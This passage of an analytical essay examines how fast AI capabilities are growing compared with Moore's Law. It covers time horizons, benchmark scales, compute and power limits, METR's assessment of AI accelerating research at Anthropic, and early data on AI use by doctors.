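If the gap between tests and real work stays the same size, even a large gap only delays the gains in real work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, real work would reach today's test results in about 18 months. For the 41-fold gap at Google, the delay would be a little over 19 months. Naam finds a gap of more than 100-fold between real work and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025. He points out that this is about seven doublings, or roughly two years.

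If the gap widens, the delay does not stay constant. For example, if test horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons double every seven, then after three years test horizons will have grown about 1,000-fold and real-work horizons about 35-fold. The gap will then be 29 times as large as at the start.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than test trends would predict. The four success rates in the November report allow a rough check over a longer period. This involves drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month, assuming a typical length of about three hours for the two-to-four-hour group and about six for the longer one.

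| OpenAI's agents on internal work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he reached his figure only after adjusting it upwards. Between the two rows, agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve became flatter. They can now do many half-day tasks that they couldn't do before, but they still fail too many short ones.

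The 50% row lies within the range of the data or close to it, and a doubling every five months is only somewhat slower than the four months or less on METR's tests. The 80% row extrapolates to tasks much shorter than two hours, and it is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March had been 14% instead of 13%, the March horizon would have been nine minutes, and the doubling time a little under eight months.

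Changes in what researchers delegate could distort both rows. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks for the agents, in which case the true growth is slower. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

With those reservations, the data suggest that the gap between tests and real work is widening, mostly at the higher success rate. At 50% success, agents are improving at real work almost as fast as on tests, so it is fair to say that real work lags by a year or two. At 80% success, even the more favourable calculation shows slower improvement than the test trend, which doubles about every four months. The evidence covers seven months at a single company, whose researchers are unusually skilled at using agents and do work that is closer to the tests than most people's.

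## Does a doubling every two years describe any AI trend?

The trends described so far double in anything from a few months to a few years, but doubling does not mean the same thing for all of them, and for some it is meaningless. A quantity can double only if its zero means "none" and its units are all the same size. Transistor counts meet both conditions, so a chip with 200 billion transistors has twice as many as one with 100 billion.

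Test scores don't measure ability on a scale with a true zero or equal units. A model that scores 0% on a very hard mathematics benchmark may still know a lot of mathematics. Epoch AI warns that raising a score from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than raising it from 50% to 55%.

### Order, distance and a true zero

Statisticians call a scale ordinal if it gives only an order, like the places in a race. The runner in second place may have finished a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences, so people can compare gaps and say that something has sped up. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which "twice as much" needs to make sense.

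Celsius is an interval scale. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the Celsius zero is only the freezing point of water. The same two temperatures are 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit, an apparent increase of 36%. They are 283 and 293 on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so the real increase is 3.5%.

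The ECI has no doubling time because its zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI presents it as an interval scale, on which a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. If the highest score starts at 150 and rises 14 points a year, it takes almost 11 years to double. Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every score without changing how well the index fits the data, and the highest score would then start at 50 and double in about three and a half years.

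An index can still show a change of pace, but only if a point stands for the same amount of ability at the top of the scale as lower down. Epoch AI compares a gain of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models with 6 points a year for other models. METR also compared slopes on an index when it found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. Infobae gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times.

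### Lewis's argument that the steps are not equal

Lewis (2026) argues in the August essay *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. He gives the example of two pupils who score six and four out of ten in mathematics. The first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better.

The ECI replaces raw scores with an estimate of ability, and Lewis traces the size of its steps back to the curve that links ability to score. Epoch AI assumes an S-shaped logistic curve, on which going from 88% to 95% takes about as much extra ability as going from 50% to 73%. With a straight line instead, going from 50% to 73% would take more than three times as much extra ability as going from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues tried both when they developed the method behind the index, and each explained 86% to 87% of the variation in scores, so the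 data give little reason to prefer one over the other.

Lewis grants that this choice has little effect on the overall trend, because a chart of the models' ranks looks much like a chart of their ECI scores. He worries more that researchers design new benchmarks to tell the current best models apart. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks got better at separating models of nearly equal ability, small gains in ability would produce large gains in scores, and the index might keep rising in a straight line. Epoch AI's calculation can correct for this only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, an assumption Lewis doubts.

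He has the same worry about the apparent speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% speed-up on the ECI, starting in April of that year, and a 40% speed-up on METR's time horizon, starting in October. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of these newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest.

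METR's task set may change in a similar way as the tasks get longer. Roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single programming steps, and most of the others are longer projects in which one failed step can ruin the result. If a model's chance of getting a step right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress would therefore seem to speed up once models had mastered the single steps and moved on to the projects. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and models may really have improved faster at the same time as the tests became more sensitive to progress. But if he is right, the two accelerations count as only one piece of evidence, which weakens the case for a faster trend since 2024.

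### How a straight line and an explosive curve can agree

The time horizon and the ECI look very different on a chart, although they come from nearly the same equation. Lewis points out that because METR's version of the equation treats the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability, the horizon depends almost entirely on the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, and completing another 6% of the tasks roughly doubles it.

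The reason is that about as many tasks take between one and two hours as take between two and four, so a model that completes another 6% of the tasks can usually handle tasks twice as long. Suppose five successive models complete 40%, 46%, 52%, 58% and 64% of the tasks, and the weakest has a horizon of one hour. The others have horizons of about two, four, eight and 16 hours. On a chart, the scores form a straight line and the horizons curve steeply upwards, although both describe the same results.

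Lewis thinks the curve has its explosive shape because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. An adult can recall a multiplication fact in a second but might need weeks with a textbook to solve one problem from a doctoral mathematics exam. Studies of human testing support this, finding that a more able person typically finishes tasks in a constant fraction of another person's time. If so, each equal step in ability multiplies the time by the same factor, and the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what people mean by ability than the horizon itself.

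### One update against all earlier progress

Lewis argues against the alternative, that capability is proportional to the time horizon, because it would make a minor version update a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks nobody believes that. He gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months later, a horizon of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon.

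This pair of models is an unreliable test. METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, which would make the gain only seven minutes. At 80% success, Lewis himself puts the gain at only 40% of all earlier progress. But he has better examples. By the same reasoning, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the halfway point between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 was roughly o3.

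Any quantity that keeps doubling gives results like these. A chip with twice as many transistors as its predecessor adds as many as the predecessor had in total. This seems unremarkable because the claim is only about the number of transistors. Lewis's test is an objection to treating a time horizon as a measure of how capable a model is, but not to the claim that models complete longer tasks than they used to.

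The ECI doesn't match people's impressions either. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have gained about twice as much over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had over GPT-3, but many people found the later step less impressive. Ho's team suggested that people had got used to the models released in between, or that the team had too little data on the older models. Lewis thinks the size of each step comes mostly from the assumed curve.

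### Task length and money

One reply to Lewis is that some of these metrics measure real things, whatever "capability" means. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier forum post, also warns against inferring speed-ups from most benchmark scores. But it makes an exception for "natural metrics", which estimate something in the world, such as METR's time horizons, how much faster people work with AI, and the profits that AI agents earn. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay says the ECI and the time horizon are the same thing in different units.

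Hours have a true zero, so a horizon that goes from one hour to two has literally doubled. The measured length of a task depends on whom METR times, but if that changes every length by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. It is harder to tell how much the extra hours are worth. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers went from a 20% slowdown with AI to a speedup of about 20%, according to Lewis, who attaches many caveats to the second figure. Naam finds much shorter horizons in real work than in tests.

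Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, since the price customers will pay for a better model at least shows what the improvement is worth to them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality. This requires estimating each model's capability on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, but neither affects the index, because it tracks prices in dollars and uses capability only to make those prices comparable.

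METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI agent can buy the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, of about 1% and 1.5%. The scale has a true zero, but two of the older models had horizons of $0, and a doubling time can't be calculated from zero.

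Even when a measure is meaningful, its doubling rate can also be a poor guide to the future. Another reader of the essay praised revenue as a measure but noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

### Why exponential inputs bring steady gains

The inputs to AI are easier to count than its abilities, and researchers know fairly well how one affects the other in the training of language models. A model's error in predicting text falls as a small power of its training compute:

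avoidable error = *A* / compute^*k*

Here *A* and *k* are constants. "Avoidable" error excludes the error that would remain however large the model is, since no model can predict every next word. Researchers call patterns of this kind scaling laws.

If *k* is 0.05, close to the value researchers measured for early language models, ten times as much compute lowers the avoidable error by only 11%. Halving that error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Reaching that amount takes a little under nine years at the fivefold annual growth of recent years, and would take 40 years at a doubling every two years.

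Capability scores lead to a similar result. The method behind the ECI assumes nothing about training compute, but in a separate estimate of algorithmic efficiency, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Under that assumption, each fivefold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, whether a company starts at 10^24 FLOP or 10^26. With their slope of 0.168, fivefold annual growth adds 0.27 units a year. Better algorithms add about 0.30. If compute doubled only every two years, it would add about 0.06 a year.

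If that assumption holds, exponentially growing inputs should produce a straight line on the ECI. A straight line doesn't mean that progress is slow or that spending has become less effective, but each year's gain does take several times as much compute as the last. These gains are still measured in ECI points, and it is uncertain whether those points represent equal steps.

### OpenAI's proposal to publish perplexity

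In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use prediction error as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that developers should agree on limits that no one would cross until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token in a long text it did not see in training. Perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

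OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. A model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1, began to produce major results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones.

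Perplexity can change little while a model's abilities change a lot, and nobody could have predicted those abilities from perplexity beforehand. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Nearly all of that progress came from post-training and step-by-step reasoning, which perplexity doesn't measure, as OpenAI admits.

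Log-perplexity has a true zero, perfect prediction, but no model can reach it. OpenAI doesn't know the floor, the lowest value a model can reach, so it is impossible to say how much of the avoidable error is gone. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, log-perplexity fell by 0.15, which is 16% of GPT-4's avoidable error if the floor is zero and 48% if it is 0.6. OpenAI expects progress to seem slower near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in ability.

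Comparing companies is also difficult, because developers test on different texts and cut them into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this by using OpenAI's test set and the same tokens. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, which matters a good deal to a hospital or a law firm. For tracking a single developer's pre-training over time, perplexity still seems more useful than training compute, because it also reflects better algorithms.

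### Where two years fits and where it misleads

The table compares a two-year doubling with the main AI trends. The third column shows how much each quantity would grow in three years if its rate held.

| What is counted | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Does doubling have a meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year doubling, for comparison | 24 months | 2.8 times | – |
| Transistors in Nvidia's AI chips, per package | 25 months | 2.7 times | Yes: twice as many switches |
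| Price-performance of AI chips | 21 months (30 over the longer run) | 3.3 times | Yes: twice the computing for a dollar |
| Training compute before 2010 | 20 months | 3.5 times | Yes: twice the arithmetic |
| Training compute of language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 125 times | Yes, but not twice the ability |
| Algorithmic efficiency, language models | about 8 months (recent estimates are faster) | 23 times | Yes: the same result from half the compute |
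| Price of a token at a fixed capability | halves in 1.2 to 3.8 months | at least 700 times cheaper | Yes, but an answer may need more tokens |
| Price of reaching a fixed benchmark score | halves in 3.6 to 5.2 months | 125 to 1,000 times cheaper | Yes: half the bill for the same score |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 3.6 months (about 7 since 2019) | about 1,000 times | Yes for hours of human work, not for ability |
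| ECI | none; 14 points a year | 42 points more | No: the zero is a convention |
| Share of US firms using AI | not constant | cannot pass 100% | Yes, but only from a share of 50% or less |

A two-year doubling fits the transistor count and, more loosely, price-performance and training compute in the decades before 2010. All three are hardware trends, since training compute in those decades probably grew about as fast as chips improved. A two-year doubling is far too slow for the other trends. After three years, a forecast based on it would be 44 times too low for more recent training compute, 8 times too low for algorithmic efficiency and about 360 times too low for the time horizon.

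The only possible exception outside hardware is the 19-month doubling time for OpenAI's agents on real work at 80% success, but that figure is too sensitive to small changes in the data to support a two-year rule.

The share of firms using AI has a true zero, so it can double from 10% to 20%, then to 40% and 80%. A fourth doubling would take it past 100%, so its growth has to slow down. A constant doubling time is therefore the wrong description, even when it fits the first few years.

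The time horizon may also come to resemble Moore's Law as a forecast that companies invest to keep up with, as chip makers did for decades. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by a researcher who wrote one of METR's tasks, argues that this investment makes the chart a partial cause of the growth it predicts. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's horizons. If developers aim for longer tasks of the kind METR can score, the trend may well continue, but it will become a poorer guide to work that METR can't score.

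The choice of trend makes a large difference to a buyer's budget. A hospital that assumed a two-year doubling would expect work that costs a dollar today to cost about 35 cents in three years. If the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the same work would cost less than a cent.

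## Can AI keep improving faster than Moore's Law?

The hospital's bill will fall from a dollar to a cent only if developers can keep improving AI as fast as they have since 2020. Most of the growth in computing power has come from buying more hardware, so shortages of electricity, chips or money could slow progress. But developers now use AI to do AI research, which could speed it up.

### Electricity and chips

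If training compute grows fivefold a year while runs get longer and use their chips better, the cluster behind the largest run has to become about 3.2 times as fast each year. Chips do only 29% to 40% more work per unit of energy each year, so the run's power demand grows about 2.3- to 2.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues found that the power demand of leading supercomputers doubled each year, which is only slightly slower.

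An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. A data centre with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, such as Colossus 2, would need about a gigawatt if it used those chips, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Four more doublings in computing power would raise that to 16 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on its hottest days. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Developers can install their own gas turbines or spread a training run over several sites, but distant sites need very fast links because the chips have to keep combining their adjustments to the model.

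If the power supply stopped growing, more efficient chips would still let a developer do 29% to 40% more computation each year, enough to double it every 2 to 2.7 years. That is about the pace of Moore's Law.

Chip supply is a looser limit for now. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. This is consistent with 77% more capital spending and 49% more computing per dollar, which together give about 2.6-fold growth. The largest clusters can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Once their share stops rising, their speed can grow only as fast as the total, which at the recent rate doubles every 8.7 months.

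Even 2.6-fold growth requires factories ordered years in advance. Only three large manufacturers make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and they also supply phone and computer makers.

### What happens if spending stops growing

Companies can keep buying power and chips as long as somebody pays for them. If the four largest cloud companies spent all of the $725 billion they planned for 2026 on equipment that lasts five years, they would need $145 billion a year from customers to cover its cost, before electricity and staff.

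Revenue is growing faster than that spending. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. However, revenue started from a much lower base, and neither can keep growing this fast for long. If capital spending rose 77% every year, it would reach $12.6 trillion in five years, about a tenth of current annual world output.

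If developers stopped increasing their spending on hardware for their largest runs, training compute would at first still grow about 2.3-fold a year (1.49 × 1.4 × 1.1), because hardware price-performance would keep improving, runs would keep getting longer, and they would use their chips better. Run length and chip use both have limits, and run length should reach its limit around 2027. Once both gains ended, only price-performance would be left, and training compute would grow 1.49-fold a year, doubling every 21 months. At the slower long-run rate for price-performance, it would grow 1.32-fold a year, doubling every 30 months.

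Without growing budgets, growth in training compute would slow to roughly the pace of Moore's Law. At 1.49-fold a year, developers would need 12 years for the 125-fold increase they now achieve in three.

Progress in the models themselves would slow much less. Ho and colleagues estimate that fivefold growth in compute adds 0.27 units of capability a year and better algorithms add 0.30. If compute grew only 1.49-fold, its contribution would drop to 0.07, and the total would fall from 0.57 to 0.37, about two-thirds of the old pace. This projection is probably too optimistic, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, and some algorithms help only in larger runs.

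### The one-off gain from reinforcement learning

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every few months only while it was a small share of total training compute. Once it reaches half, it can't grow much faster than the total, which grows about fivefold a year.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, then sped up to about tenfold a year. Early in 2026, other forecasters argued that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

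The predicted slowdown had not appeared by the autumn of 2026. The press figures for GPT-6 Astra still fit a doubling every 3.6 months. But companies don't publish how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so the slowdown may still come later, for the predicted reason.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

Developers can also choose to go slower. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for a few weeks in summer 2026 while they tightened security. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

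A short pause has little effect on a trend this steep. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a four-week pause leaves a developer's best model with a horizon about 16% shorter than it would have had. Growth then resumes at the old rate, four weeks behind. To lower the growth rate, developers would have to hold back permanently, and each would need to know that its rivals were doing the same.

There is little sign of that yet. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October, around the time of Amodei's essay or after it.

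### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

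METR's main estimate is that a capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, or about two years of the earlier progress in one year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover uncertainty from choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9.

Including all developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, so the index understates their ability. People outside the company cannot easily tell which is right.

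METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. The public can't check this guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the reasons for it to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

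The evidence that did become public is mostly indirect:

- **Polls.** Employees using the best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast.
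- **Code.** Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output. The conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.
- **Delegation.** Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, meaning that it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, it does at least large chunks of the work in over 90% of the research, but Anthropic measured no part of the research in which it works fully on its own.

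KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration in the company's AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

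### Why researchers must be much more than twice as fast

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study and did not see the redacted material.

AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each contributes half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

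Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range becomes four to nine.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help each month just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates an uplift of perhaps ten times, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passes outside.

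Cotra notes that her estimate of ten is close to the 12 in the staff polls. This is weak support, because the polls are poor evidence and her estimate could be substantially higher or lower. In OpenAI's records, agents fail more than half of the half-day tasks its researchers give them. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift at OpenAI, though Anthropic's unreleased models may be better.

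### More experiments as a rival explanation

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not rule out faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them.

Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

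software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labour if only labour grew, since 5.3^0.55 is 2.5. If labour and experiment compute grew together, 2.5 times as much of each would be enough, and labour would account for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. If the same split applied to the 80% that METR credits to AI, about 44% would be left, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

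Imas and Garicano's argument about spending and other inputs also supports this explanation, which is partly compatible with METR's. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, progress would have been slower without AI, and in that sense AI caused the whole gain. But the gain would then last only as long as Anthropic could keep buying computing power. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow AI should limit the computing power used for research.

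Todd had earlier considered whether an unusually large training run, rather than catching up with rivals, explained Anthropic's jump in the spring of 2026. Claude Mythos cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which would fit a larger run. Such a run brings future progress forward without speeding up later progress. METR's access to the training data makes this explanation less likely for the period as a whole.

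### When a feedback loop speeds up or fades

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, twice the workforce finishes the second in nine months and the third takes just under seven. The total time never exceeds 48 months, so in theory there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Some physical limit would stop this well before then.

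If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the intervals between doublings lengthen to 18 and then 27 months, and the feedback loop weakens. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

A shortage of experiments lowers that threshold. If experiment compute stays fixed, then by Greenblatt's formula twice as many researchers produce only 1.46 times as much research (2^0.55). In the loop that needed 1.5 times as much work per doubling, successive doublings now take 12, 12.3 and 12.6 months. Changing this one assumption makes progress gradually slow instead of accelerating explosively. But developers keep buying chips, so progress could stay fast even if the loop alone would slow down.

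*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) uses METR's findings to judge how strong each link in the loop is. Davidson thinks a moderate rise in capability has recently produced a large rise in useful research labour, more than he had expected. Progress about doubled without hitting a shortage of experiment compute, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims that such shortages would stop everything. He accepts that a shortage could still come later and that some algorithms may work only in larger runs.

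Tadepalli's argument weakens the point about experiments, because if Anthropic was buying more experiment compute all along, the doubling does not show what extra labour can achieve without that increase.

Before METR published its November study, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's findings do not contradict this. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, so people still set the pace for part of the work. A company can double its speed even if its feedback loop could not sustain itself without growth in the other inputs.

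### Moore's Law also needed more and more researchers

Moore's Law shows how steady exponential growth can hide a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, compares the growth in transistor counts with the research effort behind it. Keeping up the two-year doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher contributed less over time, and the industry made up for this by hiring about 7% more of them each year.

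An 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings means each doubling took about 15% more work than the one before, far below the dividing line in the example. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, Moore's Law would have sped up dramatically. It stayed a straight line on a logarithmic chart because companies can't double the number of human researchers every two years for decades.

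It is unclear whether AI research gets harder as slowly as chip research did. One could test this by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research labour and experiment compute inside a leading company. METR saw data of this kind at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

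### Forecasts

Recursive self-improvement, the RSI in Zvi's title, means that AI systems develop their own successors without people. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. Cotra's extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) within a year if the acceleration compounds. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude does, and projects that Claude will lead that research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI has the more modest goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

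Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he once did, though he is less sure that progress would then explode. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data in the next 12 months. But its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

Recent forecasts by cautious experts have been too low. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Zvi says METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration. These misses are a reason to take the fast forecasts seriously, but they do not make a straight extrapolation to the following year reliable.

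The table shows how the 50% time horizon would change under the main possibilities, starting from the roughly 40 hours that the press reports for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Pace from September 2026 | Doubling time | Horizon in September 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year doubling | 24 months | 113 hours, or about three working weeks |
| Average pace since 2019 | 7 months | about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks |
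| Recent pace | 3.6 months | about 41,000 hours, or 20 working years |

The middle row shows roughly what would happen if reinforcement learning had been a one-off gain and nothing replaced it. Even then, the horizon would be more than 12 times as long as under a two-year doubling. Progress would fall to the first row only if budgets stopped growing and algorithmic improvement also slowed sharply, and neither had happened by November 2026.

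The last row is hard to take literally because no one can time people on a 20-year task, and few jobs consist of a single well-defined task that long. A model that could complete half of such tasks might still fail at the short, unclear ones that fill most of a working day.

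## How widely is conversational AI used in medicine, finance and law, and how well does it work?

The use of AI models in clinics, banks and law firms has to be measured separately from progress in the models. Surveys give adoption rates from 2% to 86%, largely because they count different things. Some cover any kind of AI, including programs that score loan applications or flag suspicious payments. Conversational AI includes only systems that answer people in ordinary language. Tools that turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into a written note are a borderline case. They don't answer anyone, but they run on the same language models as chatbots, and surveys usually count the two together.

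A regulated industry contains a lot of work that nobody regulates. A bank needs permission to take deposits or give investment advice, but no regulator approves its meeting minutes. Adoption figures therefore mean little unless the reader knows what the software does and who sees its answers before anyone acts on them.

### Four kinds of use

| Kind of use | Who checks the answer | Medicine | Finance | Law |
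|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot used by staff | The employee who asked | A doctor looks up a side effect | An analyst condenses a long report | A lawyer asks what a statute means |
| Drafting tool | A professional, who signs off | Notes on a patient's visit | Summary of a loan application | First draft of a contract |
| Customer-facing assistant | Usually only the customer | Advice on preparing for a scan | Help with a disputed card payment | Explanation of a tenant's options |
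| Deciding system | Nobody, before it takes effect | Renewing a prescription | Approving a loan | Filing a document with a court |

The same mistake does a very different amount of harm in each row. If a drafting tool suggests ten times the right dose, the doctor has a chance to notice. If a customer-facing assistant gives that dose to a patient, the patient probably can't tell that it is wrong. A system that makes the decision itself would send the dose straight to the pharmacy.

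### Doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. The AMA listed 17 uses of AI and asked which ones the doctors "currently incorporate" into their practice. Of those who answered, 72% chose at least one, 19% chose none, and 9% were unsure what their practice offered.

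The AMA adds the 72% and the 9% to get its headline figure of 81%, which it labels "any awareness or use". Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), drops "awareness" and reports that 81% of doctors use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. But the 2023 survey had no option for doctors who were unsure, so the fairer comparison is between 38% and 72%, a little less than double.

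The figures for individual uses are much lower than the headline.

| What doctors use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
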